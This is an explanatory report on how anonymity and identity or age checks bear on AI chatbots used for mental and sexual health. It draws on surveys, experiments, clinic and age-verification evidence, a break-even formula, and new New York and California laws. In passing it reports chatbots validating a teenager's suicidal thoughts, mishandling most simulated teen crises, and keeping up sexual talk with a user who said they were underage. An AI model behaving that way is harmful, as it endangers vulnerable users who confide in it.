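# Anonymity and identity checks in AI chatbots used for sensitive matters

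## What a chatbot service knows about its users, and what each safeguard needs to know

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters. People use chatbots for schoolwork, programming and letters to landlords. They also use them to discuss things they have told nobody else, such as a possible infection, a violent partner, a drug habit or a wish to die, partly because nobody on the other end knows who they are.

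In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and given him information about self-harm (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026, *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*). Companies and legislators have since introduced or proposed safeguards. Some work for any user, while others are identity-dependent, meaning they work only if the operator (the company or body that offers the chatbot to the public) knows some fact about the user, such as their age, contact details, location or name.

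A user's identity consists of several separate facts, and an operator can learn most of them without learning the rest. People who argue about this in public tend to treat identity as one thing that a service either has or lacks. Very few safeguards require a user's legal name.

### What the operator can see

ChatGPT and some other chatbots answer people who have no account. Even then, the operator's servers receive the user's IP address, the number that routes the reply back to the right connection. This address usually reveals the user's country and often their city. The servers also receive the type of device and browser, the time and the conversation itself. A cookie, a small file that a website leaves in the browser, lets the operator recognise the browser on later visits unless the user deletes the cookie. People also identify themselves through what they type, for example by describing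 a dispute with a named employer in a small town.

An account with an email address lets the operator write to the user and link their visits together. The address may contain a full name, or it may be made up. Operators can still infer a good deal from many accounts taken together. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) breaks usage down by age, geography and gender without requiring identity documents. It infers gender from whether a user's name is typically feminine or masculine.

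A card payment normally also gives the service the cardholder's name and billing address. These details are good evidence of who is paying but rather poor evidence of who is using the chatbot, since a parent's card can pay for a teenager's subscription.

How much a chatbot operator learns from a user's identity document depends on who checks it. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that an outside company, Persona, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. The ID must show a full name, a date of birth and a photograph, though the user may cover the ID number. Persona checks the birth date, compares the selfie with the photograph and deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction but never the document itself, so it does not get the user's name from it.

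### Anonymity, pseudonymity, confidentiality and age assurance

Chatbot use is anonymous if the operator cannot tell who the person is or link one visit to another. A lot of logged-out use doesn't meet this standard, because cookies and stable IP addresses let the operator link visits. Use is pseudonymous when it happens under an account that the operator can use to link visits to each other but not directly to a legal name. A typical example is a ChatGPT account registered with a throwaway email address.

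Confidentiality, unlike anonymity, is a promise by someone who knows who you are not to pass on what you said. A therapist knows the client's name but keeps what the client says private. A chatbot account can offer nearly the reverse, since nobody has checked the user's name but employees may read the messages. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. One member used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Users who feel safe because "it doesn't know me" may be relying on anonymity when they need confidentiality, since staff can read a message without knowing who wrote it.

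Age assurance covers any method of establishing a user's age or age bracket. The weakest is self-declaration, where the user types in a birth date. Age estimation is a statistical guess from a face, a voice or behaviour. OpenAI's "age prediction" is a form of age estimation that uses signals including the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. Age verification confirms an age against a document or an official record. An age credential is a digitally signed statement that its holder is above a certain age, which the holder can show without giving a name.

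Companies do not always follow these distinctions. OpenAI lists the live selfie under "age verification", although a selfie without an identity document can only produce an estimate of the user's age.

### How many people bring sensitive matters to chatbots

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29, and 30% among people without health insurance, compared with 14% among the insured. Nine percent of all adults had talked through personal mental health concerns with a chatbot as they would with a companion. Of those who had used AI for mental health, 42% said they later followed up with a professional. For most of the rest, the chatbot was presumably the only source of seemingly expert advice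 on that occasion.

Chatbot use for sexual health, drug use, abuse and legal trouble is much harder to count, because the big surveys have not covered these topics separately. The nearest figure comes from *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 18% used them to get health information they were uncomfortable talking about. That 18% must include many people who asked about sex or drugs, but nobody can say how many. There is not even a rough figure like this for abuse or legal problems.

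Privacy is one reason people use AI for health, though not the main one. Among people who had done so, 36% told KFF that a major reason was feeling more comfortable looking things up privately, compared with 65% who wanted a quick answer.

Figures for young people's chatbot use vary a lot with the question asked. For the research organisation RAND's *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI*). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The sample represents about 42.8 million young people,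 so roughly 8 million had done this. About 63% of these users had told no one.

Other surveys report both higher and lower shares. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* puts the share at 12% among 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, who answered a narrower question about using generative AI for their mental health. Of those who had used it this way, 65% said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in.

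The high-end figure comes from another survey by The Jed Foundation, the same suicide prevention charity. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the 5,500 students surveyed used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. But the foundation recruited those students from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with it, so the result does not describe the country, and the RAND figure is the better one to use.

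Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but nearly half of 9-to-12-year-olds have used a chatbot or an AI companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited in the same NPR report. Asking users to type in a birth date evidently fails to stop many of these children.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a group that partly overlaps with the first. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so these shares amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. By October 2026, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future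 of AI* reported 1.2 billion users but didn't say whether they were weekly users. If they were, and the 0.15% share had stayed the same, the first group would now be 1.8 million people.

These numbers are shaky because, when cases are rare in a large population, even a low rate of false alarms can account for much of the total. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would contribute 0.05 percentage points, a third of the published 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially, but it gave no error rate with the figure. The detector also misses people, which lowers the estimate. The best available figure is therefore roughly a million people a week, with a wide margin of error, which is still a very large number for any safeguard to deal with.

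### The least each safeguard requires

The table sets out the minimum an operator must know about the user for each of the main safeguards to work at all.

| Safeguard | Least the operator must know | Where that can come from | Would a legal name help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis advice in the reply | Nothing | The message is enough | No |
| A helpline number | Country | IP address, or asking | No |
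| Age-based limits | One yes-or-no fact: is the user 18 or over? | Stated age, estimate, document or age credential | No |
| Follow-up after a crisis | A contact route | Email, phone number or app notification | Hardly |
| Alert to a parent | A linked adult whom the operator can reach | An invitation that the adult accepts | No |
| Emergency visit | Where the user is now | The user, the phone's location service or an address on file | Somewhat, once responders are at the building |
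| Keeping a banned user out | A way to recognise the same person | Device, phone number, card, or a credential limited to one per person | Somewhat, though names are not unique |

Advice in the reply, the first row of the table, deserves more attention than it gets. It reaches everyone and requires users to disclose nothing beyond the conversation itself, and it has had a lot of room for improvement. Saha and colleagues, who reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI, cite tests in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises and pointed the user to support in only 10%. They also cite a 2025 study in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky exchanges between young people and chatbots. Identity checks don't fix that kind of failure, because an operator that doesn't notice the crisis won't alert a parent either.

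OpenAI improved how GPT-5 handles conversations about self-harm and suicide through better training, without needing to learn anything more about its users. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, OpenAI scored the October 2025 version as behaving as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

The facts further down the table are harder to obtain, and some prove less than they seem to. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) describes linking a parent's account to a teenager's through an email invitation. Accepting the invitation shows only that someone with another account agreed, and that person could be an older cousin. An operator that wanted proof of parenthood would have to collect far more information, and about two people instead of one.

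The last row conflicts directly with anonymity, because the operator can't keep a banned person out without recognising them when they return. Pseudonyms don't solve this if a user can get a new one with just a new email address. Follow-up also conflicts with anonymity, though less severely, because the contact route has to stay attached to the conversation at least until somebody has used it.

A legal name matters most when the police have to find someone who may not want to be found, a possibility OpenAI had to consider after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. That purpose is narrow and would be a poor reason to collect a name from everyone who asks about a rash.

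An operator that holds an email address, a city, an age bracket and two years of conversations under one account can probably work out who the user is, even if it never asked. Collecting only the minimum for each safeguard therefore protects the user only if the operator also avoids storing all of that information together.

### The same sentence from two people

A 16-year-old types "I don't want to be alive any more." So does a 40-year-old.

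If both are logged out, the operator has two identical lines of text and two IP addresses. It can reply with care, ask whether the person is safe right now, encourage them to call someone, and give the local helpline, which in the United States is 988. The reply has to suit either of them because the operator cannot tell which one is the teenager. If the teenager closes the tab, the operator cannot follow up.

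With an email address on file, the operator could write to either of them the next morning. It still does not know their ages.

The first fact that separates the two users is whether they are under 18. Under OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), the service gives a version with stronger protections to users who state an age between 13 and 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. The 16-year-old gets this version if they gave their real age at sign-up or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The 40-year-old may be placed in it by mistake and would then have to verify their age to leave. The teen version changes what the chatbot will discuss and how, but it does not bring another person into the conversation.

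To send an alert, the operator needs a linked adult. If the 16-year-old's mother has accepted an invitation, ChatGPT is supposed to notify her, but there is a dispute over whether it would do so in time. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media in October 2026, describes more than a dozen newly linked accounts on which testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that linking and alerts can take hours to start working, so most of the tests had probably ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, includes both replies.

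A 40-year-old user has no parent on file and should not need one. The service can alert someone only if the user has already named a contact, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature allows. Many people in this position have told nobody. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, aged 29, who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. An alert meant for the parents of teenagers would not have covered her.

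If either user is in immediate danger, sending help requires knowing where they are. An IP address might identify the right city, but that is too imprecise for an ambulance crew. A billing address might be correct, or it might be out of date. The operator can ask the user for their location, but the user can decline to give it.

Suppose the 40-year-old had verified their age through Persona a month earlier, using a passport and a selfie, to get out of the teen version. According to OpenAI, it would have received their date of birth from that check. It would not have received the name on the passport or an address, so it could do no more for them tonight than for an adult whose stated age it had accepted without a check.

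## How anonymity affects who seeks help and what they say

When a service asks users to identify themselves, some may leave, and some who stay may withhold what they came to say. Researchers have measured withholding far more often than leaving, because comparing answers on anonymous and named questionnaires is easier than counting people who never turned up. Most of this research predates today's chatbots, so applying it to them takes some guesswork.

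### Soldiers' answers with and without a name

US soldiers returning from Iraq or Afghanistan had to put their names on a health assessment that included questions about depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and suicidal thoughts. In 2008, Warner and colleagues studied 3,502 soldiers from one infantry brigade who completed this assessment. They invited 2,500 of them to answer the same screening questions in an anonymous survey, and 1,712 did. Reports of depression, PTSD, suicidal thoughts and interest in receiving care were two to four times as common on the anonymous survey as on the named assessment.

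Among soldiers whose answers pointed to depression or PTSD, 20.3% said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the routine form. That share is too small to explain a gap of half or more between the routine form and the anonymous survey. Some of the gap may come from who chose to take the anonymous survey, and some soldiers may have held back on the routine form without feeling uncomfortable.

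Honest answers on the official form could also lead to a referral and affect a soldier's military record, while answers on the anonymous form had no consequences. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, came closer to isolating the effect of the name. They surveyed 611 British service members in Iraq in early 2009, alternately handing out an anonymous version of a questionnaire and a version that asked for full name, date of birth, service number and home address. Everyone received the same promise that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care.

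When the consequences were the same for both groups, the gap mostly shrank. Symptoms of common mental disorders were reported by 22.9% of the anonymous group and 18.1% of the named group, a difference that could easily be chance. The rates of probable PTSD were 4.8% and 1.7%. That difference was statistically significant, but it came from only 15 people against 5, and the researchers ran enough comparisons that one or two could have been significant by chance. Anonymous respondents were also more likely to agree that they would be seen as weak if they sought help (46.6% against 34.2%), so people apparently play down the stigma of seeking help when their name is attached.

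The British sample was too small to rule out a modest effect on common mental disorders, but it rules out a doubling. I think the two studies together suggest that the name matters mainly because of what people expect to happen next.

 

Asking for a name may therefore reduce candour only slightly if the operator does nothing with it and users believe that. But safeguards that depend on identity exist to allow actions such as a phone call or an alert, which puts their users closer to the position of the American soldiers.

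Neither study provides much evidence about how anonymity affects whether people leave. All but one of the 612 British personnel approached completed the questionnaire, but their commanders had assembled them for that purpose, whereas a chatbot user can close the tab. Results from civilian surveys are also mixed. Fear and colleagues cite work in which anonymity increased reports of eating disorder symptoms, and other work in which it made no difference to reports of low mood after childbirth.

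There is a good argument for collecting names even in the army, because an anonymous form can be used to count distressed soldiers but not to arrange appointments for them. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* describes an earlier study by Warner, in which more soldiers engaged with care when a mental health professional evaluated them immediately after screening than when they were referred to a later appointment elsewhere.

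### Listeners who cannot judge

The usual explanation for why people confide in a computer is anonymity, but another is that no human is watching them at that moment. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested the second explanation in an experiment they presented in *It's Only a Computer* in 2014. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, a classified advertising site, to talk aloud with a virtual human, an animated on-screen interviewer that asked where they were from, how well they slept and what they were proud of.

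The researchers told some participants that a computer program ran the interviewer and told others that a person in the next room controlled it. Regardless of what participants heard, a person actually controlled it in some sessions and a program did in others. After excluding failed sessions and participants who had not believed what they were told, the researchers had 154 people, 77 in each group.

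Participants who believed they were talking to a program reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a person was controlling it (16.5 against 18.6 on a questionnaire). They also scored lower on a measure of trying to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person actually controlled it made no difference to either score. The paper gives the effect on fear as 0.75 standard deviations, which would be large, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.4. Dropping more than a third of the participants after assigning them to groups weakens the result further.

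The experiment compared being watched with not being watched. It did not vary anonymity, since the researchers told both groups that their anonymity was preserved. But when Lucas discussed the work with USC Today, the university's news outlet, she spoke of the difference between what people will admit in person and anonymously. The distinction matters for chatbots because an operator could leave its users unidentified and still make them guarded by telling them that staff may read their messages. It could also ask for a date of birth without putting a human in the conversation.

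An interviewer who builds some rapport may draw out things that an anonymous form does not. *A Mobile Application-Based Relational Agent as a Health Professional for COVID-19 Patients* summarises later work by Lucas and colleagues with 156 military participants in two stages. Participants disclosed more PTSD symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on either the official assessment or an anonymised copy of it, though the result in the second, larger sample fell just short of statistical significance.

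People haven't consistently disclosed more to text chatbots than to human listeners. *Digital Confessions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 286 people conversed with either a chatbot or a human, with both showing high empathy in some conversations and low empathy in others. Participants feared judgement less with the chatbot but trusted the human more. They rated their disclosures as equally intimate in both cases, perhaps because the chatbot's advantage in reducing fear was offset by the lower trust in it.

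How anonymous people felt was the only factor that directly predicted how intimate their disclosures were. This is the study's best evidence that anonymity encourages intimate disclosure, but it is a correlation. The researchers controlled whether people talked to a chatbot or a human, not how anonymous they felt, and people who are comfortable opening up may also not worry much about being identified.

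One small experiment suggests the opposite, that people disclose more to a chatbot introduced as human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes 22 adults who each talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They wrote more to Sam, although most suspected that both were chatbots. The experiment had few participants and covered neutral topics like work and personal goals, where people have little to hide, so the result hardly applies to someone asking about an infection or a violent partner.

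### What chatbot users think of logins and face checks

The closest study to a test of identity checks in chatbots is *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey experiment with 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant read short scenarios about four of nine privacy and security features and rated how each feature would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful they expected it to be. No participant had to identify themselves to a chatbot.

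Three of the features concern identity. "Non-mandatory login" lets people use the chatbot without an account. "Anonymous chat" is a misleading name, because the study defined it as control over whether a conversation is saved to the account's history, and the operator can identify the user just as easily either way. Multifactor authentication lets the user require a second proof at sign-in, such as a texted code or a fingerprint.

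The researchers compared each feature with the option to delete a conversation. The table shows odds ratios, so a value of 0.46 means that the odds of a higher rating were a bit less than half those for the delete option. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Feature | Willingness to use | Feeling of protection | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use without login | 0.46* | 0.38* | 0.29* |
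| Unsaved ("anonymous") chat | 0.71 | 0.62* | 0.81 |
| Optional multifactor authentication | 0.40* | 1.05 | 0.57* |

The top row shows only that people valued anonymous use less than being able to delete things, not that they disliked it. A feature can make people more willing to use a chatbot and still get a low number here if deletion makes them even more willing.

In written answers collected by Kwesi and colleagues, 110 participants said they felt safer not being identified, while 121 felt safer with an account that locked other people out. Those who preferred accounts often worried that without a login, someone at home could read their conversations, such as a "snoopy spouse" or a relative who knew their phone's passcode. Those who preferred anonymity worried about being traced. One participant would refuse to use a chatbot with multifactor authentication because it could legally link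 the conversation to them, and another feared that being honest about mental health could bring the police to their door.

A login can protect a person from their husband but expose them to a court, and an operator can't tell which of the two a given user fears. Deletion appealed to both groups, though about a third of all participants doubted that privacy features would work as promised.

The effort of logging in matters as well as privacy. Twenty-two participants objected to multifactor authentication as a nuisance, and one said that logging in takes more energy when you're depressed. Far more participants, 109, viewed it positively, but they were considering optional protection for their own accounts, not an operator's demand for a passport. The sample also excluded everyone who already avoids chatbots over privacy, the group an identity check would be most likely to deter.

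In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a language model had classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. One user described being placed in a restricted mode and asked to verify their face. They stopped using the platform because they feared exposing personal information and being hacked or identified. Another said an app had helped them manage their mental health until it shut them out for being a minor.

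These are single posts, paraphrased by the researchers to protect the people who wrote them, and nobody confirmed the writers' ages. They show that some people leave, but they don't show how many. The minor who lost access illustrates a separate problem. The platform excluded that user after working out or being told their age, not because they refused to be identified.

Asking for a user's age has drawbacks but no benefit if the operator doesn't act on the answer. One user in the same posts told a chatbot during a roleplay that they were underage, and it continued to use sexual language.

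### How much of the appeal is anonymity

People might confide in chatbots for reasons other than anonymity. Chatbots are free or cheap, available at any hour, and unlikely to respond with shock. If anonymity is only a small part of the appeal, most users will accept an identity check.

In KFF's poll, far more people named wanting a quick answer as a major reason for using chatbots than named privacy. Cost probably explains the heavier use among uninsured adults, since it's hard to see why they would care twice as much about anonymity as insured adults.

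Young people's accounts mix anonymity with other reasons for using chatbots. Namvarpour and colleagues grouped constant availability, anonymity and low perceived judgement into a single theme, which appeared in 1,553 of the 3,930 posts. One writer valued getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment, and another could say things because no real person was there to judge. A chatbot behind an ID check would still offer both benefits, at least after the first visit, because neither depends on the operator not knowing who the user is.

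The reasons people give on average are a poor guide to who would leave if a chatbot checked identity. For the people who did name privacy, a quick answer may be worthless if it comes with a risk of exposure. That group probably includes many of the people with the most to lose, such as someone using illegal drugs or hiding from a partner. People who want a quick answer also have a reason to avoid a check that takes ten minutes and requires a passport.

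### Teenagers whose parents would find out

Sexual health clinics offer more direct evidence about whether people would leave a service. In 1999, Reddy and colleagues surveyed girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin for *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services* (2002). Of 1,118 girls, 950 responded. The researchers asked the girls what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using all or some of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases.

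The 59% includes girls who would only have put off a test or given up one service, though people often quote it as though all of them would have left. More surprisingly, 11% would delay or stop testing or treatment for sexually transmitted diseases, even though the survey made clear that parents would hear only about contraceptives. For these girls, a disclosure rule for one service would deter them from using another. Similarly, a chatbot that asked for identification only before certain conversations could discourage users from having others, since they may not notice which conversations require it or trust that the rest don't.

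Other surveys found more girls willing to keep using clinics. Jones and Boonstra (2004), in *Confidential Reproductive Health Services for Minors*, reviewed three surveys of minors at clinics, conducted between 1978 and 2001. In those surveys, 52% to 77% said they would keep coming even if their parents were notified. A later survey of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states, reported by the medical news outlet MDedge, found that most would either keep using the clinic or switch to over-the-counter methods such as condoms. About 60% said their parents already knew they went there. Notification would change little for those girls, so the overall percentages understate its effect on girls who were keeping their visits secret.

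All of these figures are girls' predictions about their own behavior, and people who dislike a proposed rule have some reason to exaggerate. Evidence from actual rule changes is therefore stronger. Connecticut required parental consent for minors' HIV tests until October 1992. Jones and Boonstra report that in the year after the state dropped the requirement, minors' visits to testing sites rose by 44% and the number of tests by 104%. Testing fell among people aged 18 to 22, whom the change didn't affect, so a general growth of interest in testing can't explain the increase among minors.

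In 1998, McHenry County, Illinois, began requiring parental consent for prescription contraceptives at its only public health clinic. Over 1999 and 2000, the proportion of births to women under 19 rose there while it fell in similar counties nearby. One county over two years is thin evidence, but it fits with the surveys, in which fewer than 5% of girls said they would stop having sex if their parents were notified.

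These findings are not quite about identity checks. The girls specifically feared that a parent would find out, so the results apply fairly well to a chatbot that alerts parents but rather poorly to one that confirms a user is over 18 without telling anyone.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Since 2023, many US states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and these laws have produced the largest body of evidence on how people react to an online check. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) used Google search data to compare states that had such laws with a weighted mix of states that did not. Searches for Pornhub, the biggest site that followed the laws, fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos, a large competitor that did not, rose by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs, which route a person's connection through another place so that they appear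 to be somewhere the law doesn't apply, rose by 23.6%.

In most of these states Pornhub blocked everyone instead of checking ages, so the figures don't mean that half of its visitors refused to show identification. Louisiana is a more useful case because Pornhub did check ages there, and its owner, Aylo, has said that traffic in the state fell by about 80%. But Aylo was campaigning against the laws, which gave it a reason to publicise a large number, and some of the missing visitors were presumably minors, whom the law meant to keep out, or adults using a VPN.

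Looking for pornography also differs from looking for help. Pornography users can easily switch to a nearly identical free site, and few would be sorry to lose a particular one. A user with two years of conversations in a chatbot has more reason to put up with a check, but a frightened first-time user who isn't logged in has about as little reason as a visitor to Pornhub. For the operator of a careful chatbot, the rise in searches for XVideos is the most worrying of these figures because it suggests that many people who leave go to a service that follows fewer rules.

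### When asking is worth it

Suppose that 100 people in need use a chatbot and each gets one unit of benefit. The operator then starts asking users to identify themselves, and 20 of them leave and get no help anywhere. For the total benefit to stay the same, the 80 who remain must each get 1.25 units, or 25% more than before.

In general, let *d* be the share of users in need who leave, and let *g* be the proportional increase in benefit to those who stay. Total benefit was 1 per person before the change and is (1 − *d*)(1 + *g*) afterwards. Identification pays only if the new total is higher, which requires

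*g* > *d* / (1 − *d*).

The threshold rises faster than the share of people who leave. It is about 5% when 5% leave, 25% when 20% leave and 100% when half leave.

People who leave don't always end up with nothing. Let *r* be the benefit they get elsewhere, as a fraction of what they would have got from the chatbot. The condition then becomes

*g* > *d*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *d*).

| Share who leave | They come to harm (*r* = −0.5) | They get nothing (*r* = 0) | Half as much help (*r* = 0.5) | Equal help (*r* = 1) | A fifth more help (*r* = 1.2) |
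|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 5% | 3% | 0% | −1% |
| 20% | 38% | 25% | 13% | 0% | −5% |
| 50% | 150% | 100% | 50% | 0% | −20% |

If those who leave find a doctor or a good helpline, the threshold can drop below zero, and checking identity would be worthwhile even if it made the chatbot slightly worse for everyone else. If they move to a chatbot that encourages self-harm, the safeguard has to achieve much more. Much of the disagreement about identity checks is about *r*. Supporters imagine a teenager giving up on the chatbot and talking to an adult, while opponents imagine the teenager finding a worse chatbot.

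The increase *g* is an average over everyone in need who stays, so the test is harder to pass than it looks. A safeguard such as a follow-up call after a crisis may do nothing for most of them. If it helps only one in ten, those it helps must gain 250% on average for the overall average to reach 25%. Later evidence from trials can help to estimate the value of such a safeguard. The safeguard must also make up for any candour lost among those who stay. If 20% leave and the rest get 10% less from the chatbot because they say less, the safeguard has to add 39% to break even.

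The simple version also assumes that the people who leave would have benefited as much as those who stay. If they would have benefited twice as much, the threshold doubles, from 25% to 50% in the example. This worry seems realistic, since the people with the most to hide are often in the most trouble. But the rule also assumes that the chatbot helps its users. If it was doing a group of them more harm than good, driving them away is a gain.

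None of the available estimates of *d* comes from an identity check on a chatbot. In the three clinic surveys, between 23% and 48% of girls would not have kept coming, which would put the threshold between 30% and 92% if those girls got no help elsewhere. Connecticut's figure is based on behaviour. If the whole 104% rise in testing came from dropping parental consent, the requirement had been preventing 51% of the tests that minors would otherwise have had, and the threshold is 104%. The threshold equals the rise because *d* / (1 − *d*) is the lost use divided by the use that remains. An operator that drops an identity check can therefore use the rise in use by people in need as the threshold, provided that nothing else changed at the same time.

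## Deciding whether to check ages or protect every user alike

An operator whose chatbot attracts both teenagers and adults can learn each user's age and run two versions, give everyone the version built for minors, or exclude minors. Excluding minors requires checking adults' ages too, just as running two versions does, because an operator can't turn away 16-year-olds without finding out which users are 16. The operator therefore has to choose between checking everyone's age and building one product that is safe for users of any age.

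Until recently, American operators could also avoid some duties by not asking users' ages. SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026 and gave minors extra protection only when the operator knew they were minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that what an operator knows may depend on what information it collects.

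Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). New laws in New York, California and Colorado are most relevant here because each deals with users whose age the operator does not know. All three take effect on 1 January 2027, although most of California's duties do not apply until July.

### New York restricts anyone it has not checked

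Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, which an operator may offer to a user in the state only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used a permitted method to determine that they are not one. An operator that never checks ages fails the second condition, so its adult users get the same chatbot as a 12-year-old. This includes logged-out adults, because the law applies to users in the state whether or not they have an account.

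Although the title refers to AI companions, the text covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation. Customer service bots are exempt, and so are research and technical tools, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. ChatGPT would not be exempt because it can discuss almost anything.

Seven of the twelve features concern how the chatbot presents itself. It may not suggest that it is human or alive, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or mislead minors about being a machine. The seventh feature covers any other simulated companionship that the state attorney general identifies. The eighth is remembering personal matters. The last four are producing content that promotes or facilitates things like suicide and drug abuse, encouraging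 users to keep secrets or avoid professional help, putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails, and producing sexually explicit material.

Some of these rules are hard to apply. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, finds it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (quoted in LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). A chatbot that writes "I'm worried about you, please call someone tonight", as a good friend might, plausibly breaks two of the rules, because the message implies human emotion and makes an emotional appeal. "This sounds serious, and you can call 988 now" probably breaks neither. Operators will presumably choose the second, colder message, because each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000.

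To offer the full version, an operator must follow the state's rules for checking ages. Until the attorney general's regulations take effect, the standard in the law itself applies. A typed birth date counts only if the user says they are a minor. The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator.

The word "either" weakens that last requirement considerably. A face scan attached to a named account would satisfy it because the scan doesn't use government ID, even though the user isn't anonymous. The choice of methods is also part of the interim standard, so how long it lasts depends on the regulations. The duty to delete age-check information immediately is firmer because it applies regardless of the regulations, except where other laws require the operator to keep any of it.

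### California lets operators treat every user as a child

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires an operator either to determine each user's age or to apply the main protections for children to everyone, according to the final text reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots because it depends on what a system can do, not on how the company markets it. An operator might argue that a logged-out version with no memory falls outside the law because it cannot sustain a relationship, but no court has ruled on that argument.

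Operators determine a user's age differently in apps and in browsers. For apps, a separate California law requires the phone's operating system to collect an age at account setup and pass the app an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. An operator whose chatbot receives this signal is legally treated as knowing the user's age range. In a browser, where there may be no signal, the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. The state attorney general's proposed regulations, due to be final by the end of 2026, would let operators use face estimation, government ID and cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration.

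California would therefore reject a birth date typed into a chatbot but accept one typed in when setting up a phone. This makes some sense because a parent often sets up a young child's phone, but a 16-year-old who set up their own may have entered any age they liked.

An operator that does not check ages must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, including romantic talk, excessive flattery, claims to be conscious and discouraging the user from sharing health or safety concerns with a suitable adult. It must also turn off memory and push notifications by default, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day. It may change these defaults only if it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. An adult who wants more than two hours a day must therefore prove their age, even on a service that has chosen not to check ages.

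Adults would notice another of the 14 restrictions more, which bars the chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a health condition unless it is a regulated medical device. Roughly a third of American adults in Pew's survey used chatbots for health purposes. If an operator applied the restrictions to every user, those in California could expect vaguer answers about a rash, for example. The restriction allows general information, but a cautious company might provide less than it allows.

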